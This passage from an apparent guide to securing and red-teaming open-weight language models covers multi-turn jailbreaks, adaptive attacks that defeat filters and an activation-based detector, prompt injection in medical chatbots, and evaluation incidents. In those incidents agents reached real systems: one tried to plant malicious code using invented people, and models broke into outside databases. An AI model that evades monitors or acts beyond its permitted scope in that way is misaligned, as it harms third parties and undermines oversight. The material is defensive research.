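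These were small models with no chat training, tested with multiple-choice questions, so the results don't show how a large model that can use tools would behave. They also depend on removing nearly all of the relevant text. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out some hazardous biology text and cut several other biology datasets by about half. After similar retraining, the model performed about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that had seen the full datasets. This is weak evidence because the two models differ in other ways, but a model can presumably learn a fact from the half that remains.

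### Testing what an attacker could build

Since attackers will change the model, the releaser should test a changed version. In OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, the published model scored zero on one set of questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. After retraining, it beat the approximate expert score of 20%, a capability that measuring only refusals would have missed.

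Wallace and colleagues considered an attacker who had a skilled team and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They retrained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in two areas and compared it with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives beginners meaningful help in creating known threats.

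| Area | What the team added | Result | Compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Training to comply, practice with a web browser, specialist data | Large gains on several tests, but still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures | Slightly better on one of OpenAI's tests and worse on the others; about equal on an outside group's tests |
| Cybersecurity | Practice on 264 hacking challenges, with a terminal and a web browser | Little or no gain, and no success on simulated networks without hints | No better on any test |

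The cyber result was poor partly because the original model never refused the cyber tests, so removing refusals didn't improve performance. Most failures came from bad time management and clumsy tool use, which extra hacking practice didn't fix. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model didn't reach High in either area. OpenAI then released the original model.

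OpenAI ran the tests and judged the results itself, though an outside organisation, SecureBio, helped with some of the biology. The researchers admit that their training data was limited and their tools simple, so a real attacker might get further. Attack methods also keep improving after a release, and anyone can try them on the released model. A releaser should therefore leave a margin below its risk threshold.

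OpenAI also asked how much gpt-oss would add to what attackers could already download. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. This comparison is reasonable, but the releaser also needs an absolute limit that doesn't change when a competitor releases a model. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if no single release adds much. If each new model were 5% more capable than the best one available, ten releases would increase capability by 63%.

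### Releasing in stages, or not at all

A developer can offer a new model through an API first, then give the weights to a few vetted researchers and publish them only if both stages go well. The API stage shows how people try to misuse the model while the developer can still withdraw it. The researchers can test what happens when someone retrains it. But each additional copy increases the chance of a leak, and the protection from limited access ends when the weights become public.

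Withholding a model's weights is the only reliable way to stop outsiders from retraining it, provided nobody steals them. It also denies the model to operators who need to keep their data on their own machines, and to researchers who study how models work. Withholding is justified if a retrained version could give beginners substantial help with an irreversible harm, such as a biological weapon. It is harder to justify if the worst retrained version does nothing that existing open models can't do. In cases between these two, a developer can remove more of the dangerous material from the training data, train a new model and repeat the worst-case test, but adding more refusals won't fix the problem.

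### Attackers can practise before they arrive

An operator who hosts an open-weight model can use every stage of defence that an API provider uses, but some are less effective. Suppose one in 100 of an attacker's prompts gets past the model's refusals. On a closed API, the attacker would make about 99 failed attempts before the first success, and the provider could notice them. With an open-weight model, the attacker makes those attempts on a private copy and sends the operator only the prompt that worked, so limits on attempts and bans for repeated failures do nothing to prevent that preparation.

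Attackers can also practise on open models before attacking closed ones, because jailbreaks often transfer from one model to another. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which prompts built on open models worked more than 45% of the time on GPT-4 and Claude 1, both now very old. An attacker who practises on the operator's exact model doesn't have to rely on transfer.

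The attacker still can't practise on the parts the operator keeps private, such as its system prompt, its guard models and its own fine-tuning. Any of these may cause a prepared prompt to fail, which forces the attacker to experiment where the operator can see it. The operator should therefore treat even a few blocked requests as a warning if they are unusually polished.

### Choosing a model that resists long conversations

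Many published jailbreak scores come from single messages. Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025), in the Cisco study *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, also tested conversations. They sent 1,024 single messages to each of eight open-weight models. They then had another model pursue 96 harmful goals through conversations, typically of five to ten turns, using five strategies for each goal. The strategies included gradual escalation, role-play and splitting a request into harmless-looking parts.

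| Model | Attack success rate (ASR), one message | ASR, conversation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.0% | 92.8% | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.7% | 87.0% | 5.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 12.7% | 86.2% | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% | 4.4 |
| Phi-4 | 6.4% | 54.2% | 8.5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4% | 48.4% | 6.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.4% | 39.7% | 6.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.3% | 25.9% | 1.7 |

Cisco's headline claim is that attacks spread over a conversation succeeded 2 to 10 times as often as single-message attacks, but its figures give ratios from 1.7 to 8.5. The average success rates were 64.2% for conversations and 13.1% for single messages.

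The gap may come more from repeated attempts than from conversation length, since an attacker in a conversation can respond to a refusal and try again. If each message had an independent 13.1% chance of success, at least one of seven would succeed 63% of the time, almost exactly the average for conversations. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) compared the same prompts in both formats on older models and found a much smaller difference, 21.0% for single messages and 24.1% for several turns. If repeated attempts are the main cause, ending a conversation after two or three refusals could help as much as a better filter.

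Cisco sells defences against these attacks, and it used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a very old model, both to attack and to judge the answers, so the exact rates are uncertain. The large differences between models are more useful, although Gemma's low rate may partly reflect its small size, since a weak model can try to comply and still fail to give a harmful answer.

Closed models have the same weakness. Cisco's follow-up, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), found that closed models rank differently in single-message tests than in conversation tests. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that success rates for conversation attacks on the study's 15 models ranged from 7.9% to 88.3%. Operators can't avoid the problem just by switching to an API, but they can choose an open or closed model that does well in conversation tests.

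### Six defences that check or change the input

Operators often try to protect a local model by wrapping a ready-made defence around it. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) audited six such defences on six local models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. It used 100 jailbreak prompts, most of them fluently written and taken from public sources such as Reddit and GitHub.

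Five of the defences deal with single messages. One makes several copies of the prompt with random typing errors and takes a majority vote on the answers. Another deletes text from the end of the prompt and checks the rest. Two others rewrite the prompt, one by masking some words and asking the model to fill them in, and the other by paraphrasing the whole text. The fifth flags text that a language model scores as statistically unusual. The sixth monitors a whole conversation and was tested on harmful requests spread over four turns.

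| Model | ASR, one message, no defence | ASR, one message, range across five defences | ASR, four turns, with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0–5% | 21.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0% | 0–11% | 75.7% |
| Phi-4 14B | 24% | 11–38% | 56.1% |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56% | 28–62.5% | 59.9% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0% | 0–1% | 5.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0% | 0% | 34.9% |

Across all six models, the average success rate for single messages was 13.3% without a defence and between 10.7% and 16.0% with one. The defences were mostly designed for attacks that add a string of odd characters to a request, which typing errors can break and a statistical filter can detect. A fluent story about a character who explains something dangerous has no such string, and a faithful paraphrase keeps the story intact. The statistical filter never flagged a prompt as unusual. A similar filter was more useful in Luo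 and Han's tests, so its value depends heavily on which attacks an operator expects.

Pratap and colleagues emphasise that 11 of the 30 combinations of model and defence did worse than the model alone. Some of these increases are probably due to chance, because five of them come from two defences that are designed only to decide whether to block a prompt and so shouldn't make a model more likely to answer. The strongest case is Phi-4, where the version with typing errors raised the attack success rate from 24% to 38%. A difference that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time in one comparison, but it is less surprising among 30. Masking and refilling words cut the rate on Granite from 56% to 28%, which is much less likely to be chance. The researchers also didn't measure how often the single-message defences blocked legitimate requests.

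The conversation monitor performed worst. It flagged 12.1% of the conversations in which the attack succeeded and 15.1% of those in which the attack failed. The researchers didn't run the same conversations without the monitor, so nobody can tell whether it prevented anything.

Against single-message attacks, choosing a different model made far more difference than adding any of these defences. But DeepSeek-R1, which refused every single-message attack, complied with about three-quarters of the attacks spread over a conversation. An operator who chose it for its perfect single-message score would have made a serious mistake. OLMo was the only model that did well in both tests.

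The audit covers only one class of defence. It didn't test output filters or guard models that classify the meaning of a prompt, such as those in CASCADE's light combination. It also used attackers who didn't adapt, so the defences failed under fairly easy conditions.

### Detectors that read the model's internal activity

An operator with the weights can also monitor the model's internal activity. JBShield, for example, uses this activity to compute one score for harmful content and another for signs of a jailbreak, and flags a prompt only if both are high. Its developers reported a 0% success rate for adaptive attacks on Llama 3 8B.

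*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) retested JBShield on the same model against an attacker who had the weights and knew exactly how the detector worked. JBShield flags a prompt only when both scores are high, so the attacker only had to keep one of them low. In the strongest test, an automated search produced a candidate attack for 88 of 100 harmful requests, and 53.4% of those candidates (47 of the original 100 requests) got a harmful answer without being flagged. Attacks succeeded up to 30.7% of the time against the full version of JBShield, which also adjusts the model's internal activity when it detects a problem.

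This weakness matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed one. Anthropic's probes also read internal activity, but its customers don't have Claude's weights and can't see that activity. Anyone can reproduce Llama's internal activity on their own machine. An operator might keep secret the examples it used to set up the detector, but the attack kept working when Derya and Sunar varied the number of these examples between 10 and 50.

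They also propose a replacement that checks for unusual patterns across several layers of the model. Their best attack, designed with full knowledge of the new detector, succeeded only 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computing power. This is promising, but JBShield's 0% also came from its own developers. Until other researchers have attacked the new detector, an operator should use it only alongside a filter that works differently.

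### A procedure for operators

Operators should choose a model by how well it resists attacks in conversations. They can use published tests to make a shortlist, then test those exact models with their own system prompt and the kinds of request their users send. They should record the result for each attack strategy as well as the average. In Cisco's test, attackers' success rate against Gemma ranged from 19.8% with role-play to 32.6% when they kept rewording refused requests. Operators should finish any fine-tuning before the final test.

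Pratap and colleagues recommend writing down what each defence assumes before installing any. If a defence assumes that attacks contain strange text, an operator who expects fluent role-play can reject it without a test. The operator should then run the same attacks with and without each remaining defence, and look for models or requests where it makes things worse.

**3. Guard models should come from a different family than the main model.** If both come from Llama, for example, they may share blind spots, and an attacker who studies one may learn about the other. At least one guard should check the answer, and at least one should see the whole conversation. McKenzie and colleagues' advice to train guards further on private data also applies.

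An operator who can't check every full answer could try Cai and colleagues' design, in which several very small models draft answers to the prompt and a guard reads the drafts before the main model starts. The guard missed 32.4% fewer jailbreaks on average than when it read only the prompt, although the benefit varied greatly between tests. Its accuracy on harmless prompts stayed at 98%.

**4. Tool and data restrictions.** Chang and colleagues advise against letting a model's output trigger other services if this could affect security. Where the job requires it, the other service should enforce the limits. A model that answers staff questions about holidays needs access to the holiday policy but not to the payroll database. These restrictions still work if an attacker has perfected a jailbreak on their own copy of the model.

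**5. The operator should pin the version.** The operator should download the weights from the original developer, since altered copies can circulate under similar names, and record a checksum, a short code that changes if the file changes. They should also record the system prompt, the settings and the software that runs the model, and rerun the safety tests before changing any of these or the weights. A compressed version that runs on cheaper hardware may refuse less often than the original, and an automatic update could install it unnoticed.

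**6. The operator takes over patching.** An API provider looks for new jailbreaks and changes its filters when it finds them. A local operator has to give this job to a named person, who follows published attacks, adds each relevant one to the tests and updates the guards. Cisco also recommends regular risk assessments. If the work takes one day a week at $800 a day, it costs about $42,000 a year, which should be included in any comparison with the price of an API.

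The operator should also decide in advance when to switch the model off. It can't retrain a model quickly, but it can disable a tool, restrict access to a few users or move to a second model it has already tested.

### When to run a model locally

Privacy is the strongest reason to run a model locally. Requests and documents can stay on the operator's own systems, so no outside company has to store or review them. The operator still has to protect its logs, and a jailbreak can expose any records the model can read.

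An operator who runs the model locally also controls when it changes. Nobody else can suspend it, as Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5, or replace it without warning. The operator can keep the same version for years if necessary, but will need to update the guards around it as attacks improve.

Security teams have another reason to use a local model: they can set its limits themselves, whereas a hosted model may block penetration testing, as Fable 5 does, or refuse to analyse malicious code during an incident. The team should run the local model on a separate system with few users and no access to the systems the team defends, because a model that refuses less is also easier for an insider or a hidden instruction to misuse.

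The main argument against running a model locally is that the operator has to take over much of the work a provider would do, including searching for new jailbreaks. A provider can also see the same attack arriving from many customers, while a local operator sees only its own traffic. The best closed model may also resist an attack far better than an open one, as Gray Swan's prompt injection tests showed.

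A small company that wants a public chatbot and has no security staff should usually buy access to a well-tested API. A local model makes more sense for a company that has confidential documents, a limited group of known users and someone to maintain the defences. A company can also use a local model for its confidential files and an API for its public website.

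## Internal red-teaming: test with more access than the attacker will have

Once an operator has chosen a model and its defences, its own testers have to try to break them. The choice of defences depends on the access that real attackers are likely to have, but the testers should have more, because they have less time than attackers and need to find out why an attack failed as well as whether it failed.

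Suppose a shop gives a tester an ordinary customer's account, and after two days she hasn't jailbroken its assistant. The shop has learned only that one person couldn't do it in that time. If she can also see the filter's scores, she may notice that it blocked one of her prompts for scoring 0.51, just above the threshold of 0.50, so a slightly different prompt would probably have got through. If she can switch the filter off, she can find out whether the model itself would have refused.

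Internal testers should therefore get the design documents, the system prompt, the filters' scores and a way to turn off each layer. If the operator has the model's weights, testers should also be able to inspect the model's internal activity or even retrain it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A company that builds on an API can give testers this access only to its own layers. It should get the provider's permission first, because trying to obtain harmful outputs violates developers' usage policies, according to AI Frontiers.

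Testers with this much access may find attacks that no outsider would. They can check whether each finished attack works without that access by sending it through the public interface from an ordinary account. If it does, anyone who finds or buys it can use it.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The best evidence for testing this way is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), which tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defences had attack success rates (ASRs) near zero in their original evaluations. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

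Two of the defences mainly target jailbreaks, and the researchers tested the other ten against prompt injection. In their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes an attack, scores the system's response and uses the score to improve the next attempt. One version made as many as 800 attempts per scenario. The table gives that version's results for defences around Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a benchmark in which an agent handles tasks such as email and travel bookings. The fixed attack is a standard text that comes with the benchmark.

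| Defence | How it works | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, adaptive attack | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Marks the untrusted text so that the model doesn't follow instructions in it | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Prompt Guard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 72% |
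| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MELON | Runs the task a second time without the user's request and compares the actions | 0% | 89% | 58% |

PIGuard held up best, but with it the agent completed only about half as many legitimate tasks as it did without a defence.

Defences that rely on training did no better. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, had an ASR of 2% on this benchmark according to its developers, but the adaptive attack raised it to 96%. Of the two jailbreak defences, a safety prompt called RPO let through 98% of attacks and circuit breaking let through 100%.

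The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, a newer model, with or without a defence, so a vendor could have put a useless filter in front of this model and truthfully reported an ASR of 0%. The adaptive attack succeeded 75% of the time without a defence and between 47% and 81% of the time with one.

In the same study, the attack against MELON on another model, Llama 3.3 70B, succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and 95% when the attacker had full knowledge of it. Keeping the design secret would have prevented only about a fifth of the successful attacks in this test.

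Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants. The contest and the automated search had 29 scenarios in common. At least one person succeeded in every one of these, while the search succeeded in 69%. But each scenario had many human attackers and only one run of the search. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, one succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. An operator with one in-house expert should therefore use an automated search as well.

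The researchers wanted to know whether each defence could fail, however much effort the attack took. For an operator that monitors accounts, the effort matters too. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, successful searches needed a median of 13 attempts without a defence and 46 with PIGuard. The extra attempts give the operator more chances to notice the attacker and close the account.

Nasr and colleagues did not test agents that settle on a plan before reading any untrusted text, because the attacks would certainly fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Such agents can do fewer kinds of task, but where the task allows it, fixing the plan first is probably better protection than adding another filter.

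### Seven steps for a test

1. **Fix the harmful outcomes.** The shop might list "shows a customer someone else's address" and "approves a refund above $50", and say what evidence would prove each. It should also decide whether an attack counts if it spoils the user's own task. Participants in Nasr and colleagues' contest had to complete the user's task as well as the attacker's, but the comparison with the automated search counted only the attacker's.

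2. **Test each layer alone, then remove the layers from the full system one at a time.** Suppose 4 of 200 attacks beat the full system, 5 beat it without the input filter and 60 beat it without the output filter. On this set, the input filter adds almost nothing and the system depends heavily on the output filter. The testers should also search for new attacks on each layer, since the old ones may be poorly suited to it.

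3. **Test the full system as an outsider.** An ordinary account also tests the limits and bans that a special test account may skip. The testers should record how many attempts they made before anyone noticed.

4. **Include conversations and tools.** A model that refuses every single-message attack may still give way over a conversation, as DeepSeek-R1 did. For an agent, the testers should plant instructions in its documents and check what it does to dummy accounts, because a polite refusal is worthless if the agent has already sent the money.

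5. **Fix the number of attempts, and give plain requests the same number.** In Luo and Han's tests on the old model Vicuna, plain harmful requests with no disguise succeeded 58% of the time within 5 attempts and 98% within 80. An attack that used a language model to reword the requests reached only 91% within 80. Without the plain requests for comparison, that attack would have looked very effective.

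6. **Check the judge against human labels.** People should label a sample of answers without seeing the judge's decisions.

7. **Repeat the test after every change of model, prompt or filter.** A short set of known attacks may be enough for a small change, but a new model needs a new search.

### When the judge is wrong

The judge in an automated test is usually a language model that classifies each answer as harmful or harmless. Luo and Han note that these judges still miss some harmful answers and flag some harmless ones, and that no judging method, including a majority vote among several judges, clearly agrees best with people.

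False alarms matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 answers are harmful, and a judge catches 76% of harmful answers but also flags 2% of harmless ones. It flags about 8 harmful answers and 20 harmless ones, so the tester reports an ASR of about 2.7% when the true figure is 1%. If human labels have revealed the judge's error rates, the tester can correct for them:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

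Here that gives (2.74% − 2%) / (76% − 2%), or 1%. The correction is unreliable when the reported rate is close to the false alarm rate, because a small error in either rate changes the result a lot. In this example it would be better for a person to read all the flagged answers, plus a random sample of the others to look for missed successes.

An automated search can also learn to exploit the judge. One attack program used by Nasr and colleagues raised its score by repeating a string many times, which showed nothing useful about the defence, so the researchers checked all the attacks by hand. A tester who can't do that should at least count the final successes with a different judge from the one that guided the search.

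### What zero successes can show

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 attacks at random from a large pool and none succeeds. If a fraction *p* of the pool works, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, so the tester can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of the pool works. For *n* attacks with no successes, this upper limit is roughly 3/*n*.

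| Tests without a success | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance that 100 attempts include a success, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 3% |

A clean result is therefore weak evidence about an attacker who can make as many attempts as the tester did. To be 95% confident that such an attacker has at most a 5% chance of success, the tester needs about 58 clean tests for every attempt the attacker can make. Banning each account after ten attempts makes this practical, because 584 clean tests would then be enough for a single account.

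The bound also gives no information about attacks outside the pool that the tester sampled. FAR.AI's pool held more than 100 million combinations of techniques, so a 0.3% success rate within it would still mean more than 300,000 successful combinations. On Grok 4.5, an expert's choices from the same techniques were universal jailbreaks about 13 times as often as random ones, so skilled selection within the pool can do far better than the average.

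The calculation assumes independent tests and a perfect judge. If the tester makes 100 attempts on each of ten harmful requests, the 1,000 attempts still cover only ten requests, and as many as 26% of similar requests could be vulnerable. If the judge misses a quarter of successes, the bound for 1,000 tests rises from 0.3% to 0.4%. The formula doesn't apply to an adaptive search, because each attempt depends on the ones before it. If such a search finds nothing, the tester should report how long it ran and what it tried, but not a percentage, which would suggest too much certainty.

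### Why a new system prompt needs a new test

Operators often change a system prompt without thinking of it as a security change. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) prepared attacks on seven open models in their default state, then sent the same attacks after adding one of five system prompts. Each prompt gave the model a personality, and none mentioned safety.

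In the most extreme case, a prompt that made Llama 2 7B conscientious raised the attack success rate from 2% to 58% (from 1 to 29 of 50 requests). One of the prompts had the opposite effect on Llama 3.1 8B, lowering one attack's success rate from 54% to 2%. Harmful requests without a jailbreak never succeeded under any prompt, so testing only those would have missed the problem.

Everyday instructions had similar effects. Llama 2 13B had an ASR of 14% by default. Among 15 role prompts that users had shared online, one for a philosophy tutor raised the model's ASR to 64%, while one for a performance engineer lowered it to 4%. These effects were hard to predict from the wording, and a personality that made one model safer sometimes made another less safe.

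Park and colleagues found that in 18 of 21 model-attack combinations, at least one personality prompt gave a higher ASR than the default. That count exaggerates the problem a little, because the highest of five results will often beat a single result by chance, and some of the increases are only one request in 50. The models are also old. But the large changes are far too large to be chance, and because the attacks were tuned to the default, an attacker who tuned them to the personality prompt might do even better.

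The study changed only the system prompt. A new model or filter could plausibly matter as much, as xAI's uneven progress between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5 suggests. Operators should keep every attack that has worked and rerun the whole set before each release. They also need to keep adding new attacks, because developers will eventually fix everything in the set, and it will then prove little, like any other static attack.

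### Tests that reached real systems

Testers often switch off a system's safeguards, which makes the test environment itself a risk. Two sets of incidents in 2026 showed how this can go wrong. Both happened in capability evaluations, which measure how well a model can hack, not in jailbreak tests. But a jailbreak test of an agent may use a similar setup, with tools connected and filters off.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how its models broke into the systems of three outside organisations during hacking exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that had built the exercises. The models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that protect the released versions. In the most serious case, one model got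 into a database containing several hundred rows of real data.

Anthropic found the three incidents in July by searching 141,006 test runs, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face compromise. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by the time of the report hadn't noticed anything.

The search had missed a fourth incident, from January. In a later assessment, Anthropic also withdrew part of its first explanation, which had described the incidents as closer to operational failures in which the models believed they were in a simulation. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that they were reckless in pursuing their tasks.

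The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access. Its *Incident Report* (August 2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with the providers' cyber classifiers switched off. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total against real people and organisations. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to argue for it. The project's human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

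AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of discovering the problem, but the activity had begun three days earlier. The evaluation had no monitoring of its own, so AISI detected the problem through its general security monitoring. The agents also had no instruction to leave outside systems alone. In several runs, a faulty prompt made it appear to the agent that the task couldn't be completed within the rules.

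### Protecting the test environment

A jailbreak test of an agent with tools needs all the precautions that follow. A test of a chatbot that only writes text needs fewer, but it still needs rules for storing the results.

Network isolation comes first. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks testing partners to run cyber evaluations in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, whose only outside connection is to the model's API. Someone should verify the isolation before every evaluation. Partners should also have the model try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access. OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox through a previously unknown flaw, so isolation can't be the only protection.

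The agent's credentials should work only inside the test. A hospital testing an appointments assistant should give it invented patients and an account that expires the same day. None of the assistant's passwords should open the real records. Anthropic advises keeping the API keys outside the sandbox, where the agent can't read them.

Prompts should state which systems the agent may touch. Anthropic recommends phrasing limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a claim that there is no internet access may be false. Testers should also confirm that the agent can complete the task by permitted means. In one of the July incidents, the invented target shared its name with a real company's website, which a quick search would have revealed.

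Live monitoring should cover the agent's actions and network traffic as well as its reasoning. Anthropic later ran a new monitor on the record of its most worrying incident. The monitor missed the incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block actions, caught the behaviour reliably.

Someone also needs the authority to stop a test without asking the person who wants its results. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's new tools are designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and to pause the activity automatically if staff can't resolve the alert in that time. A smaller operator can name one person per shift and give them a switch that cuts off the agent's network access and credentials. That person should try the switch before the test starts.

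After testing, the operator has a collection of working attacks and perhaps some dangerous answers. It should encrypt them, restrict and log access, and delete any harmful text it no longer needs. Most colleagues need only a description of the weakness and the result of the fix. The operator should also keep the files out of any system where an AI assistant reads documents, because a stored prompt injection may still work on that assistant.

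### Outside testers and bug bounties

Internal testers know the system well, but they may share its designers' assumptions. Anthropic says that testing by the US and UK government institutes materially improved its security. Outside testers can also create risks, as the misunderstanding behind the July incidents shows. A contract should specify who checks the isolation, who watches the test and who can stop it.

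How a bug bounty pays participants affects which attacks they find. Nasr and colleagues offered $200 for the shortest successful attack in each challenge, which encouraged people to keep looking after the first success. An operator that pays only for the first report may get one attack and learn little about similar ones. It could instead pay extra for techniques that work on several of its listed outcomes.

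A small operator may not need a bounty, but it does need a published address for reports, a promise not to take legal action against people who follow its rules, and a named employee who replies. If a reported jailbreak also works on the underlying model without the operator's prompt, the operator should report it to the provider.

### Whether to publish a jailbreak

The case for confidentiality is that a working jailbreak is useful to attackers until someone fixes it. Publication gives it to people who could not have found it themselves, and it may work on other companies' models. Google has argued that such problems need long-term work, which would make early publication more dangerous. AI Frontiers disputes this, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

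Secrecy also causes problems. According to AI Frontiers, Anthropic's bounty programme for weapons-related jailbreaks forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks, even resolved ones, without the company's consent, and OpenAI's confidentiality agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. It's unclear whether a researcher bound by such an agreement may warn another company whose model has the same weakness. Customers and governments can't tell how often safeguards fail or how long repairs take. Some researchers refuse to sign these agreements, which are meant to prevent public disclosure, and publish their findings on social media instead.

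Software security has had a compromise since 1988, when the CERT Coordination Center began taking reports of flaws, working with the affected companies on fixes and publishing the details after a delay. An AI Frontiers article proposes a similar clearing house for jailbreaks, which would also grade their severity. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT's process. The tool depends on developers choosing to take part. One co-author of the article runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and might benefit from a larger role for outsiders, but that doesn't determine whether the argument is sound.

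For most jailbreaks, a time limit on secrecy is better than permanent secrecy or immediate publication. The researcher could tell every affected developer at once and, after an agreed period of perhaps 90 days, publish the general method, its severity and the date of the fix. The exact prompts and any dangerous answers should stay private for longer, since the public can judge a developer's response without them. This works less well for open-weight models, because a fix never reaches the copies people have already downloaded. A researcher who finds a serious jailbreak in an open-weight model should warn the developer and the known operators, and may have good reason never to publish the prompt.

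## Healthcare and finance: identify the harms, the attackers and the legal duties

In a hospital or a bank, a harmful answer may be worded like any ordinary sentence, so a filter trained on weapons or malware will probably let it through. Detecting the harm requires facts about the patient or customer.

| Harmful answer | Why it is harmful | What a check would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| "Take 10 mg twice a day" | The correct dose is 1 mg | The drug, and the patient's age, weight, kidney function and other medicines |
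| "You can wait until Monday" | The symptoms need emergency care | Everything the patient has reported, including in earlier messages |
| "This fund would suit you" | The customer can't afford the likely losses | The customer's finances, and whether the assistant may give advice at all |
| "The balance is $4,210" | The account belongs to someone else | Who has logged in |

General safety tests often leave such harms out. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) contains 500 adversarial prompts about threats to national security and public safety. It covers fraud and scams but excludes risks that mainly affect an individual's well-being.

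Researchers in both sectors say that harmful content can be hard to recognise. *Learning to Conceal Risk* (2025), a study of attacks on language models in finance, notes that financial harm is often implicit in content that looks legitimate, and cites earlier work in which general-purpose guardrails missed many finance-specific risks. In medicine, Lee, Jang and Choi (2026) point out in *MPIB* that a dangerous answer can have a professional tone and all the usual disclaimers.

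### Patients, fraudsters, employees and planted documents

| Attacker | Access | Possible aim in healthcare | Possible aim in finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient or customer | Their own account | A controlled drug, or permission to ignore a symptom | A waived fee, or a loan they don't qualify for |
| Fraudster | A new or stolen account | Other patients' insurance details | A payment to the wrong account |
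| Employee | The staff assistant and the records behind it | A neighbour's medical record | A customer's transactions, or help hiding a trade |
| Author of a planted document | Can send a letter, scan or invoice, but may never see an answer | A changed drug recommendation | Changed bank details on a payment |

A patient who gets past the safeguards may not think of it as an attack. Someone who can't reach a doctor may ask again, stress that the problem is urgent and mention that a friend who is a nurse approved the idea. A public API provider might close an account after a series of blocked requests, but a health service that did this could cut off a person who needs help. The service should transfer the conversation to a nurse or give emergency contact details instead.

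An employee may not need a jailbreak. If a bank's assistant can read every account but a clerk is allowed to see only those at one branch, the clerk can ask the assistant for the others. The request looks like legitimate ones, so the bank has to check it against the clerk's permissions.

Staff who handle a document may not be able to see instructions planted in it. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* lists hidden characters, metadata and images among the places where instructions can be planted. A hospital whose model reads scans therefore can't rely on staff to spot them by glancing through incoming documents.

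### Prompt injection in medical advice

The clearest test of prompt injection in medical advice is *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, December 2025). The researchers simulated conversations between a patient and a chatbot in 12 clinical scenarios. A program added hidden instructions to one of the patient's messages, and the researchers recorded whether the model then recommended an unsafe treatment. They ran each scenario three times per model, with and without the instructions, for a total of 216 conversations.

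Some injections used the patient's details to promote a product such as red ginseng. Injections promoting more dangerous treatments supplied invented research or clinical guidelines. The main test covered three small, cheap models. The researchers later tried a refined attack on three flagship models, but only in the scenario where a pregnant patient with nausea is told to take thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects.

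| Model | Scenarios | Unsafe recommendations after injection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12 | 36 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 12 | 36 of 36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12 | 30 of 36 |
| GPT-5 | Thalidomide only | 5 of 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Thalidomide only | 5 of 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Thalidomide only | 4 of 5 |

The overall attack success rate (ASR) in the main test was 94.4%, with one injection per conversation. Without injection, the small models gave the unsafe recommendation in 4 of 108 conversations and the flagship models never did. In 69.4% of the attacked conversations, the model repeated the unsafe recommendation two turns later, after the patient had asked about safety.

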